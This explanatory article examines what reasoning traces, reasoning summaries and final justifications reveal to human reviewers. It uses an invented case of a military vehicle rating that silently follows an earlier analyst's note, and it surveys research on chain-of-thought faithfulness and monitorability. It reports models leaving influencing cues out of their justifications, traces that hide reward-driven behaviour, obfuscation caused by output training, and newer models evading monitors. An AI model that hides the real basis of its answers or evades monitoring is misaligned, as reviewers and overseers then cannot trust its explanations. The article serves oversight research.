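# Reasoning traces, reasoning summaries and final justifications: what each tells a human decision-maker

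## The three texts and how they are produced

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write working text before it answers. Someone who has to act on the answer will often want to know what it is based on, and might find out from three texts. The reasoning trace is the working text exactly as the model generated it. A reasoning summary is a shorter description of the trace for the user, usually written by a second model. The final justification is the set of reasons that the model gives the user in its answer.

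These texts overlap a good deal and can look alike on a screen, but they are produced differently, so they differ as evidence of why the model recommended what it did. The difference matters most when the stakes are high and the reviewer, the person who reads the output and decides whether to act on it, has few other ways to check it. One example is military decision support, in which software helps staff interpret intelligence and weigh options.

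### From input to answer

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it uses the user's input and everything it has written so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. A reasoning model produces its whole output this way, with marker tokens separating the output into two parts.

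OpenAI (2025) gives a minimal example in its guide to the output format of gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters, so the operator can read the full trace). The user asks what 2 + 2 is. The model emits a marker that opens a channel named "analysis", where it restates the question, notes that this is simple arithmetic and writes an instruction to provide the answer. It then emits a marker that opens a channel named "final", where it writes that 2 + 2 = 4. Both channels contain ordinary text, and the blog post *What Is Reasoning* explains that a parser detects the analysis marker and routes what follows into a separate stream. The model keeps scratch work out of the final channel only because it was trained to, and the post describes older models that, with thinking switched off, wrote their reasoning into a command-line tool instead.

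In symbols, the whole process is:

P(trace, answer | input) = P(trace | input) × P(answer | input, trace)

Each factor on the right is a product of probabilities, one per token. In the last factor, the answer depends on both the input and the trace, so a detail in the input can affect the answer either by changing the trace or directly, without changing the trace.

Changing the reasoning trace can change the answer, at least in the open-weight models tested in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, where Einstein appeared more than 99% of the time. They then inserted a reason to leave Einstein out into the trace, as if the model had written it. Over 50 such questions, the expected item appeared in only 7% to 44% of lists after the insertion,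 depending on the model and the kind of reason. When asked why the item was missing, the models mostly gave a different explanation. They acknowledged an outlandish inserted reason (hatred of humans) in 1% to 18% of cases, and a mild one in 14% to 71%.

That result is relevant to a reviewer who asks a model "why?" after the fact, and so is a detail of the gpt-oss format. OpenAI tells developers in its guide to remove the old trace from the input after the model has given a final answer and before the next question. The explanation is then new text that the model writes without the old trace in its input.

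Nearly all frontier models use the Transformer architecture, which passes information through a fixed number of layers for each token. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it again. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough chain of sequential steps must therefore pass through the trace, which serves as the model's working memory. They add that a short judgement may need no working memory, and that even on a hard task the trace may hold only some of the relevant reasoning.

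Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) object to the names "reasoning trace" and "thinking trace" in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, because the names suggest that the text follows human-like steps and shows how the model thinks. This is a fair warning, but "reasoning trace" need only mean the text that comes before the answer. How much that text reveals has to be tested by experiment.

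### What training does to the trace and the answer

Developers produce reasoning models largely through outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards the final result and not the reasoning that led to it. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the process in unusual detail. An early version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was rewarded only for giving a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the right tags. Its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek-AI had human annotators rewrite sample traces in a conversational style, used a language model to rewrite more in that style, and added a reward for keeping to one language. The first-person voice in these traces is therefore partly a product decision, and DeepSeek-AI concedes that this voice "may elicit unwarranted trust".

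DeepSeek-AI used a different process for the answer. To make training examples of readable solutions, it gave a language model the question and the trace and told it to write a clean solution that stayed faithful to the trace and added no new steps. Later in training, a reward model scored responses to general questions for helpfulness, based only on the final text. Without the trace as input, the reward model could reward an answer for reading well but could not check whether it matched the trace.

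Korbak and colleagues argue that when training does not directly supervise the trace, the trace may contain things that training penalises in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. A raw trace is less polished than an answer, but developers may still have shaped it. DeepSeek-R1's developers restyled its traces and scored them, together with the answers, for harmful content, so the argument applies to that model only in part.

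### Where the summary comes in

The summary comes after the model has written its trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) defines an output record with one field for the raw trace and another for a summary. It advises developers to show users only the summary. In OpenAI's own products, a summarizer model writes the summary and also screens out harmful content. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers, likewise states that a different model writes the summary and that the thinking model never receives it. Companies differ in which text they show, but a summary produced this way cannot have influenced the answer.

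Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, rank the texts by their distance from the model's internal computation. The raw trace is nearest, followed by the processed trace and then the explanation for users. Each step away can lose information or add distortion. A summarizer may cut the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a reader needs to judge confidence, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. An explanation for users may favour clarity or persuasion over fidelity. Li and colleagues argue for these claims, but their experiments cover only internal activations and raw traces.

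### A truck in a rail yard

An invented case illustrates the differences. An analyst's tool, built on a reasoning model, must rate a vehicle in an aerial photograph of a rail yard as civilian, undetermined, or probable military transport. The tool receives a file containing the image, a map, and an earlier analyst's note about a similar truck in the same yard. The note reads "Assess military" and gives no reasons. With the note, the tool returns "probable military transport", but when the operator runs it repeatedly on the file without the note, it nearly always returns "undetermined".

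The trace reads:

> It's a flatbed with four axles and a load under a tarp, maybe 10 m long. The cab looks like a commercial make. There's no escort, and there are no markings I can read. It could be construction plant. There's a depot 3 km off, but the cement works is closer. On the image alone, it's undetermined. Wait, the file has a note from an earlier analyst, who wrote "assess military" about a similar truck in the same yard. They gave no reason, but they may have had better imagery. I'll go with probable military transport and cite the axles, the tarp and the depot.

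A second model turns this into a summary:

> The model examined the vehicle's size, load and surroundings, considered civilian explanations, and weighed the wider context, including earlier reporting, before choosing a rating.

And the answer contains this final justification:

> This is probably a military transport. The vehicle is a heavy four-axle flatbed with a fully covered load about 10 metres long, consistent with the movement of an armoured vehicle. It stands 3 km from a known military depot.

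The note appears plainly in the trace, is reduced to "earlier reporting" in the summary, and is missing from the justification. The justification also omits the verdict on the image alone and the cement works, though nothing in it is false. Because the rating comes first, the model was already committed to it when it generated the reasons. Real models often produce omissions like these. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that the planted hint was mentioned in the trace but not in the answer in 55.4% of the influenced cases it examined.

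### Faithfulness, plausibility, monitorability and reveal rate

Faithfulness is how far a text reports what produced the answer. Plausibility is how convincing the text is to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating the two. They imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case. The rail-yard justification is of this type, because it is brief and professional but leaves out the one thing that changed the rating.

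Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, because any explanation simplifies the process it describes. The rail-yard trace is much more faithful than the justification, but it may not be completely faithful. The reason it gives for trusting the note ("they may have had better imagery") might have played no part in the decision. Perhaps the word "military" in the file was enough to shift the probabilities. Nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. One such proxy is running the tool with and without the note, which shows that the note mattered but not how.

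Monitorability is how well a reader, human or machine, can detect a given behaviour from a text. Some definitions cover more than text. *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, includes a system's actions and outputs in the evidence, while OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) refers to how well one can identify particular aspects of a model's actions. All of these definitions require naming the behaviour. Suppose it is "the rating rests on an earlier human judgement". A careful reviewer will catch that in the trace, might suspect it from the summary, and cannot detect it from the justification. A hurried reviewer may miss it even in the trace, which makes the trace less monitorable for that person but no less faithful.

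The reveal rate measures one part of this. It is the share of influenced answers whose accompanying text acknowledges the cue. A cue is something in the input that can change the answer, such as the note in the file. An influenced answer is one that matches the cue and that the model would not otherwise have given. Anthropic compares the test to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam and then checking whether the student's written reasoning mentions it. In its experiments, two reasoning models from early 2025 had reveal rates of 25% and 39%.

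Suppose the operator runs the tool on 200 files with such notes, and the note changes the rating in 80. The calculation excludes the other 120 because the note made no difference in them. If the trace mentions the note in 48 of the 80 cases, the summary in 20 and the justification in 4, the reveal rates are 60%, 25% and 5%.

Reveal rates depend on what counts as acknowledging, which is unclear for a phrase such as "earlier reporting". *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) used automatic pattern matching with a list that included "expert", "notice" and "note that", so a sentence such as "note that the load is covered" would count. Hao and colleagues set a far stricter test for their inserted sentences, requiring the model to restate the inserted reason and present it as part of its own decision. Reveal rates from studies with such different rules are not directly comparable.

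### Two questions for the reviewer

A reviewer looking at the rail-yard output may want to know whether the rating is right or what produced it, and the two questions are easy to confuse. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that an explanation can be objectively correct and still unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion by a different path. For example, the truck may really be carrying a tank even if the model didn't use that fact to reach its rating.

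The justification helps somewhat in judging whether the rating is right, because it makes claims that the reviewer can check against the photograph and the map. A wrong axle count, for example, would be a reason for doubt. But the justification is useless for learning what produced the rating. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an extreme fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because the sensible-looking explanations go with correct answers, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model decides.

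The trace has the opposite weakness. It reveals the note, but reading it can't establish whether the note was right, because that depends on what the earlier analyst saw. A close reading can also miss substantive errors. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three language models the trace from a code-security analysis, along with the code, the final answer and the reference answer, and asked how correct the analysis was. For one model's analyses, the jury's verdict was exactly right 42% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have been right 53% of the time. Across three models' analyses, the jury marked as incorrect only 4 of the 34 that human reviewers had judged incorrect. Two people who labelled one model's analyses agreed with each other far more than the jury agreed with either, so the poor results seem to be due at least partly to the jury rather than the material.

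How the tool reached its rating can matter even when the rating is right. The tool took its rating from the earlier analyst's note, but its justification cites the axles, tarp and depot. If the reviewer has already seen the note, the justification will make it look as if a person and a machine reached the same view independently, and the reviewer will become more confident in the rating. But there is still only one judgement, the analyst's, and nobody has given any grounds for it.

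## What AI companies show their users

In the rail-yard example, a careful reader of the trace finds the earlier analyst's note, but with most leading commercial models the reviewer would have no trace to read. The company that runs the model keeps the trace and sends back the answer, with or without a summary, and the developer of the analyst's tool decides how much of that to show. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI describe what they send back in public developer documentation, which covers their standard services. Government customers may have different terms.

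### How the policies changed

OpenAI set the pattern in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), included traces for several showcase problems, but users would otherwise see only a model-generated summary. OpenAI's reasons were user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the traces, for example to check whether the model was manipulating a user. It admitted that the decision had disadvantages, and to make up for some of them it was teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

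This remedy would barely help the rail-yard reviewer, because the justification in that case already repeats useful ideas from the trace but still leaves out the note.

In early 2025, by contrast, users could read the reasoning traces of two prominent models. DeepSeek released R1 with open weights and visible traces. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also returned its full thinking, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, a page for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud service. However, Anthropic encrypted passages that it withheld for safety reasons. AWS lists the next generation, Claude 4, as returning a summary, with the full thinking encrypted. Google's Gemini models also moved to summaries.

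### The position in late 2026

Developers' software sends requests to these models and receives responses through an application programming interface (API). Anthropic's *Thinking*, OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describe what the responses contain. The table compares the three companies' models with open-weight models, as of November 2026 for Anthropic and OpenAI and June 2026 for Google.

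| Models | What the API returns by default | The most a developer can request | Form in which the full trace travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer Claude models (Opus 4.7 onwards) | Answer only | Summary | Encrypted signature |
| Older Claude 4 models, with thinking on | Answer and summary | Summary | Encrypted signature |
| OpenAI's reasoning models | Answer only | Summary, on models that support it | Opaque item, sometimes sent to the developer in encrypted form |
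| Google's Gemini models | Answer only | Summary | Encrypted signature, in some responses |
| Open-weight models | Depends on the operator's software | Full trace | Plain text |

Anthropic is the most explicit of the three companies. It tells developers that what they see "is never the raw chain of thought" (a common name for the trace), and that no display setting returns it. Developers can also omit the summary, and the main benefit Anthropic gives for doing so is that the answer starts to appear sooner. The customer pays for every token of the trace whether or not the summary is shown. Newer Claude models omit the summary by default, so a developer who doesn't change the settings will build a tool that shows the reviewer only a final justification, perhaps without having decided to.

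Users can't reliably get around this by asking the model directly. On several recent Claude models, asking the model to write out its internal reasoning in the answer may lead to a refusal, which Anthropic's system labels "reasoning_extraction".

Claude can work as an agent, calling tools such as a search engine or a file editor. Recent models can write a short progress update before a tool call, telling the person watching what they have found and what they will do next. If the developer has turned summaries on, a summary of each update arrives in the same kind of block as a summary of the reasoning, and Anthropic warns that software cannot tell the two apart. A reviewer may therefore be reading summaries of notes that the model wrote for an audience, which are more like a final justification than a trace.

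OpenAI returns a summary only if the developer opts in, and for its latest models the developer's organisation may first have to verify its identity. Readers can easily mistake a summary for the reasoning trace itself, because the two can be similar in style. In OpenAI's own example, the question is "What is the capital of France?" The summary begins "I'm looking at a straightforward question" and later discusses adding a hint of Paris's charm to the reply. The first-person voice makes it look like the model's private notes. Anthropic's sample summary, for a problem about greatest common divisors, is even easier to mistake for a trace, because it consists of a clipped instruction to use Euclid's algorithm and a few lines of arithmetic.

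In its guide, Google encourages developers to study the summaries when a model gives an unexpected response, to see how the model "arrived at its conclusion". This assumes that the summary matches the trace and that the trace matches the process that produced the response. Google doesn't try to establish either in the guide.

How much users see of a Grok model's reasoning also depends on which company's service they use. xAI offers developers "summarizations of the model's internal reasoning" for grok-4.3, since followed by grok-4.7, according to its *Model Capabilities*. Google Cloud's *Reasoning for Grok Models* says that customers who use a Grok reasoning model through its service get only the answer and a count of the tokens used for reasoning, with no reasoning text.

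Open-weight models are the exception. Modular, which makes software for running models, documents a response field that holds the model's chain-of-thought text. Google Cloud's Spanish-language guide to open models, *Consideraciones para los modelos abiertos*, prints a sample response from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, apparently to a user who asked what the model is. The trace includes deliberation about whether to mention a version number, a note that nobody has requested disallowed content, and a draft of the reply. Anyone who runs gpt-oss can read this kind of text, which OpenAI withholds from customers of its commercial models.

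Even with an open-weight model, the reviewer may not see the trace. OpenAI advises developers to show users of gpt-oss only a summary. The developer Armin Ronacher regrets that companies hide traces, but he concedes in *What Is Reasoning* that the visible ones can be long and confusing, which he thinks is probably a good reason to keep them apart from the normal display. The operator of an open-weight model can still store the traces and go back to them when someone questions a recommendation.

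### When the summary does not arrive

A developer who asks for a summary may still not get one. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum that began around July 2025, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, one user reported that more than 90% of responses lacked the detailed summary they had requested. Another said they received summaries about 25% of the time. OpenAI staff eventually attributed the problem to the model's behaviour, which was worse in long conversations and when the model called tools before answering, and said the company had reversed the change responsible. Several developers replied that the problem persisted, and one reported it with GPT-5 as well.

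One developer in the thread worked around empty summaries by having a second language model write "fake" reasoning for the interface. OpenAI does not release the trace, so the second model can't have read it. Users would have seen a fluent account that was not based on the first model's reasoning, and they would have had no way of knowing this.

A year later, *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries* reported that empty placeholders had replaced the summaries in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by 9 July 2026. OpenAI removed the placeholders within days, but a test in the same piece suggested that most of the content was still missing. The test put the same puzzle, about finding a counterfeit coin among twelve, to the same model through Codex and through the paid API, with a request for a detailed summary both times. Codex returned five headings, such as "Designing 12-coin weighing strategy",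 while the paid API returned whole paragraphs, so in this test the amount a customer could see depended on the product they used.

In *Missing Gemini thought summaries*, a developer reported a similar problem with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, whose summaries had suddenly stopped appearing unless the software received the response piece by piece. The Japanese edition of Google's guide, *Gemini の思考*, says that some summaries may be empty or missing even when everything works, for instance because some types of thinking content, such as images, may have no text summary.

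Forum posts like these come from people with a problem, so they can't show how common missing summaries are, but they do show that a missing summary is ambiguous. The developer may have switched summaries off, the service may have failed, or the model may have answered without writing a trace, which Anthropic says can happen with simple requests. The token count helps to tell these apart. The response that started the o3 thread had an empty summary but recorded 512 reasoning tokens, so the model had written a trace. A tool for high-stakes work could display the count where the summary is missing, so that the reviewer knows whether there was a trace to summarise.

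### Researchers who took the summary for the trace

Shiromani and Richter (2026), in *A False Average*, sent requests to 55 reasoning models through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, and sorted the models by whether they returned the raw trace, a summary, an encrypted block or nothing. They classed 35 as returning the raw trace, including all the open-weight families and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok returned only a summary and encrypted data.

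The finding that Claude returns a raw trace contradicts Anthropic's documentation. It would have been right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Shiromani and Richter report the same behaviour across each company's family of models, and Anthropic says that any reasoning text its current models return is a summary. If Anthropic is right, the survey's count of 35 models that return a raw trace should exclude the Claude models.

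Shiromani and Richter probably misclassified Claude's summaries as raw reasoning because of a label in OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens*, which describes three types of reasoning data called summary, encrypted and text. It defines the text type as raw reasoning with an optional signature, and its sample record for that type includes the name of Anthropic's format. Claude's summaries arrive as readable text with a signature, so they fit the text type in form even though they are not raw. Shiromani and Richter cite this label when they define their raw category, and they mention Claude's signatures. They then treat Claude's text as a raw trace in an experiment that compares it with a summary from an OpenAI model, so the error affects that comparison as well as the count.

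*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on technical ways to govern AI systems in use, credits Anthropic with choosing transparency. It lists "enabled", "summarized" and "omitted" as display modes and says that "enabled" returns the raw trace. According to Anthropic's documentation, "enabled" is instead a value of a separate setting that turns thinking on for older models, and the developer still gets a summary or an empty block. The paper correctly describes OpenAI as offering only summaries.

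Resellers may pass the same confusion on to customers. Vercel, which sells access to many companies' models, tells customers that responses from Grok 4.20 Reasoning include chain-of-thought traces, which they can log "for debugging and auditing". Shiromani and Richter found only summaries and encrypted data from Grok, and xAI describes the readable text from grok-4.3 as a summary. A customer who relied on Vercel's description might well log summaries for auditing and believe they were the traces.

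These people work with the models professionally and had the technical documentation to hand. A reviewer looking at a panel headed "Reasoning" has much less information. The reviewer can again use the token count as a crude check. If the service reports thousands of reasoning tokens and the panel shows two paragraphs, the panel shows a summary. Similar lengths would be weaker evidence that the panel shows the full trace, since a summary of a very short trace could be about as long as the trace.

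### The case for hiding traces, and its critics

Companies also have a commercial reason to withhold traces, because competitors can use them to improve their own models. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller and cheaper model on the outputs of a larger one. Traces are especially valuable for this because they contain the working as well as the result. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), an essay from the US-based Social Science Research Council, notes that OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of using distillation to create R1. A trace can also help another model without any training. OpenRouter's documentation includes sample code that pastes DeepSeek-R1's trace for a question into the prompt of a small OpenAI model to get a better answer.

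OpenAI guards even the opaque reasoning items that its API passes between requests. If a conversation moves to another model family, a less capable model or another organisation, the API drops the earlier reasoning as "one of our safeguards against distillation". These protections are not perfect, and Ronacher wrote *What Is Reasoning* after a paper described how to extract traces from closed models. The risk of copying seems a good reason not to publish traces to everyone, but it is a weaker reason to refuse them to a vetted customer whose contract forbids using them for training.

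Misuse is another concern. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) accepts that developers have legitimate grounds for caution, because models sometimes include dangerous information in their traces. For example, a model might work through a hazardous procedure in its trace before declining to describe it in the answer. Anthropic says it returns summaries to prevent misuse, though its guide does not explain what kind of misuse.

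OpenAI's other argument, from the o1 announcement, is that a trace is useful for monitoring only if the model can write freely in it. The company must therefore not train the model to make its traces polite, compliant or pleasing to users. But without that training, the traces may contain things that the company would not want users to see, so it hides them.

The last step does not strictly follow, because a company could show its traces without training on how people react to them. The argument depends on the further claim that once the public can read the traces, every offensive or embarrassing passage tempts the company to train such passages away, and the traces gradually turn into another text written for an audience. DeepSeek restyled and scored R1's visible traces, which gives this claim some support. But this is only one case, and it doesn't show that DeepSeek would have left the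 traces alone if it had planned to hide them.

Even if the argument holds, the benefit goes first to the company. OpenAI wrote that a hidden trace, if it is faithful and legible, "allows us to 'read the mind' of the model", where "us" means OpenAI. The company may monitor traces for manipulation or other misbehaviour, but it has no particular reason to look for a vehicle rating that rests on an unexplained note, which is a problem for this one customer and breaks no rule.

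Developers objected from the start. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison wrote that he was "not at all happy" with the decision to hide the traces, because he values interpretability and transparency in the models he builds on. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* argues that hiding traces determines whether users, and outside auditors who examine a model after release, can follow how it reached its answers, which makes it more than a technical choice.

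Suppose the rail-yard tool runs on Claude, its operator logs every response in full, and an inquiry later asks why the tool rated the truck as a military transport. The log will contain the complete trace, but the inquiry won't be able to read it, because the trace is encrypted in the signature Anthropic sends with each block of thinking. The inquiry can run the tool again with and without the note to find out whether the note mattered. To work out how the tool reached its rating that day, it will have only the summary, if the developer asked for one, and the justification.

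As a compromise, Davies and Bearman propose that companies give qualified third parties raw traces and the relevant details of how the model is built. They argue that outsiders need the traces to reproduce the measurements AI companies publish of how informative their models' traces are. With access, outsiders could also notice early if a model stopped reasoning in readable text, which users who see only summaries might miss. Some outside evaluators already have limited access, including METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and has run a pilot. Davies and Bearman want to go further, with evaluators who work inside the companies or an independent body that checks the companies' claims.

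This would address many of the companies' concerns, since a few vetted evaluators are unlikely to train a rival model or misuse a dangerous passage. The public would learn how far to trust a given model's traces in general, but the rail-yard reviewer deciding whether to accept a single rating would still be reading the summary.

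## Theoretical arguments about what each text can reveal

The rail-yard reviewer sees only a summary, so how much they lose depends on what the trace could have revealed. Researchers have tried to work this out from how developers train models and how the models compute. Their arguments mostly suggest that the trace can reveal more than the final justification, but only under conditions that a case like the rail yard may not meet.

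### What training rewards

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards only the result, so it shapes the trace indirectly. Korbak and colleagues compare the trace in this respect to the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. If copying the note led to more correct ratings, training would reinforce the copying without penalising a trace that admitted it. The final justification differs because developers also train answers to satisfy readers, as DeepSeek-AI did with its helpfulness scores. Persuasive reasons may score well even if they did not influence the rating.

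This argument shows only that training doesn't push the model to hide things in the trace. Training doesn't push the model to report them either, so the trace may leave them out. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open-weight models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions and never depended on the trace. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but training rewarded only answers that exceeded it. In another, the instructions were to give preference scores to two responses that people had liked equally, and training rewarded scores that favoured Google's Gemini over Anthropic's Claude. By the end of training, the answers followed the reward against the instructions 87% of the time on average, but a language model that read the traces flagged only 18% of those cases. On the word-limit task, the traces were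 mainly about staying within the limit, while the answers could be three times as long as it allowed.

Training caused this behaviour, so the prompt contained nothing for the trace to mention. When Yan and Hewitt added an inferred description of the reward to the prompts during training, the traces discussed it more openly, and monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The rail-yard note is in the file, so a trace could mention it. But if a tool had learned in training to rate covered loads near depots as military, that habit might never appear in its traces.

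Training on the answer can also change the trace, since the same parameters produce both. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this can happen. A model trained to write safe-looking answers may generalise and write safe-looking traces as well. And because the answer depends on the trace, a safe-looking trace makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so the reward reinforces both. *Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (chain of thought; lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. A model was penalised in training for mentioning in its answer that it had cheated in a certain way, and it stopped mentioning this in its reasoning too. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind pointed out to them that the result came from a single task and that the cheating probably needed little or no reasoning.

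Sometimes the trace affects the reward directly, even by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this happened in around 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that it was at least the second such incident at Anthropic. The harm probably depends on the reward. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* proposes that the danger comes from rewards on the trace that conflict with what the task requires. In one test, a length penalty forced a model tracking coin flips to use abbreviations, and readers could no longer tell for certain what it was reasoning about.

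Evidence also suggests that ordinary training can make traces more informative. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models with rewards for correct answers and the right format. They scored monitorability from 0 to 1 by multiplying the share of influenced answers that a monitor flagged by the share of other answers that it did not flag. The peak gain within the first 300 training steps was between 0.06 and 0.17, depending on the training data. Over the next 500 steps, the further change ranged from −0.04 to +0.09. However, the researchers linked the gains mainly to more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt, not to answers that depended more on the traces.

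Models also seem to have limited control over what they write in their traces. Several models did poorly when OpenAI tested this ability, which OpenAI took as a sign that they might also struggle to hide their reasoning from a monitor. But OpenAI has since reported that its newer Astra models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when instructed to.

Korbak and colleagues call the trace a fragile opportunity for this sort of reason. They also make no recommendation on showing traces to users, because visible traces create a temptation to clean them up. The trace starts with an advantage over the justification, but that advantage depends on details of training that only the developer, and not the reviewer, knows.

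### What a model has to write down

Another argument for the trace, which doesn't depend on incentives, is that a model sometimes can't do a task without writing down its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this need from a mere tendency to write reasoning down. The tendency may disappear in the next model, so the need is a more reliable basis for oversight.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this need in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat a model as a network of simple operations, each taking at most two numbers. Operations that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so adding eight numbers takes three rounds. The depth of a computation is the length of the longest chain of operations that must run one after another in the shallowest network of reasonable size that computes the same function. Opaque serial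 depth is the greatest depth between consecutive readable points, such as two consecutive tokens of a trace.

Finding the shallowest network is generally intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds. For Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B, the bound is

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the length of the text in tokens. Doubling the length adds only 20 steps. A task that needs a longer chain has to use the trace as working memory, where 1,000 tokens let the model chain 1,000 passes through the network.

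The bound is generous, though. Reading "Assess military" and choosing one of three ratings should fit easily within a single pass. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) suggests treating the trace as a scratchpad for work that needs memory or planning, not as the model's account of itself. On this view, there is no strong reason to expect a simple clue to appear in the trace, since writing it down would waste tokens. A clue that takes some working out should appear, and in METR's experiments with planted clues, such clues almost always did.

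The rail-yard note is a simple clue that the model could have used without writing it down, so it appeared in the trace only because the model happened to include it. If the earlier analyst had instead left a wagon number and a timetable, and the tool had to work out from them that the truck had come from a tank factory, at least some of that reasoning would probably have had to appear in the trace. The necessity argument therefore protects a reviewer least against the simplest influences, such as a colleague's unexplained verdict or a leading phrase in the request.

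A hard task doesn't remove the problem, because the cue may still be easy. The tool might need pages of working to track forty vehicles through a week of photographs, and the note could still tip the final choice without a mention. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, prove a general version of this point. They use mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another on average. Let X be the input, Z the trace, O the answer and Y a property of the answer that a monitor wants to detect, such as cheating in a piece of code. Then

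I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The left side measures how much the trace reveals about the answer once the input is known. It is above zero if the model needs the trace to do the task. But all of that information may fall in the last term, which covers the rest of the answer, in which case the trace reveals nothing about the property of interest.

The necessity argument also assumes that a model cannot carry out long chains of steps without writing them down. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, Kahn (September 2026) reported that part of OpenAI's Astra uses "recurrent depth", which sends tokens through the same block of layers several times without writing anything in between. Critics mainly feared that other companies would take the technique further. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) cite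 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of the company's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The depth they measured in open-weight models has grown slowly in recent years, but they warn that designs which pass hidden states along a whole text could increase it greatly.

How much a model can work out without writing it down depends on more than its depth, because a model can learn to do more within the same number of steps. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought Astra could apparently solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged Astra was harder to monitor but said it still appeared to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks need. That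 offers little reassurance to the rail-yard reviewer, because the reviewer's tool has a simple task.

Calculations of opaque serial depth also depend on which text counts as interpretable. Google's DiffusionGemma refines its text through several intermediate versions. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the model's opaque serial depth at 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma model if those versions are interpretable, and 28.6 times if they are not.

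### Reasoning or merely text

Kambhampati and colleagues doubt that users can interpret traces at all. Some of their evidence comes from models trained to find paths through mazes. The training data included records of A\*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check whether each trace was a valid search. Whether a trace was valid was only loosely related to whether the path was correct. The researchers then trained models on swapped traces, which paired each maze with the search record of another. Accuracy remained high, dipping only when the training data mixed correct and swapped traces. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy further, even in models trained on swapped traces, whose traces remained almost entirely invalid.

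Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that traces may help because they give the model a consistent pattern to fit, whatever the pattern means. They accept that some passages may make sense to people as reasoning, but say this may be accidental and is no basis for trust. A user who needs to trust an answer should check the answer or have a reliable program do so.

That is sound advice for deciding whether the truck is military, but it is less decisive about what produced the rating. The maze models learned from search records in a fixed format, whereas large language models first learn from huge amounts of human writing. Korbak and colleagues argue that this gives language models a strong tendency to use words roughly as people do, although they expect that heavy reinforcement learning could erode it. A weak argument can also be evidence of what produced a rating. "They gave no reason, but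 they may have had better imagery" is a weak reason to adopt the earlier analyst's rating, but it is very useful to a reviewer who wants to know where the rating came from.

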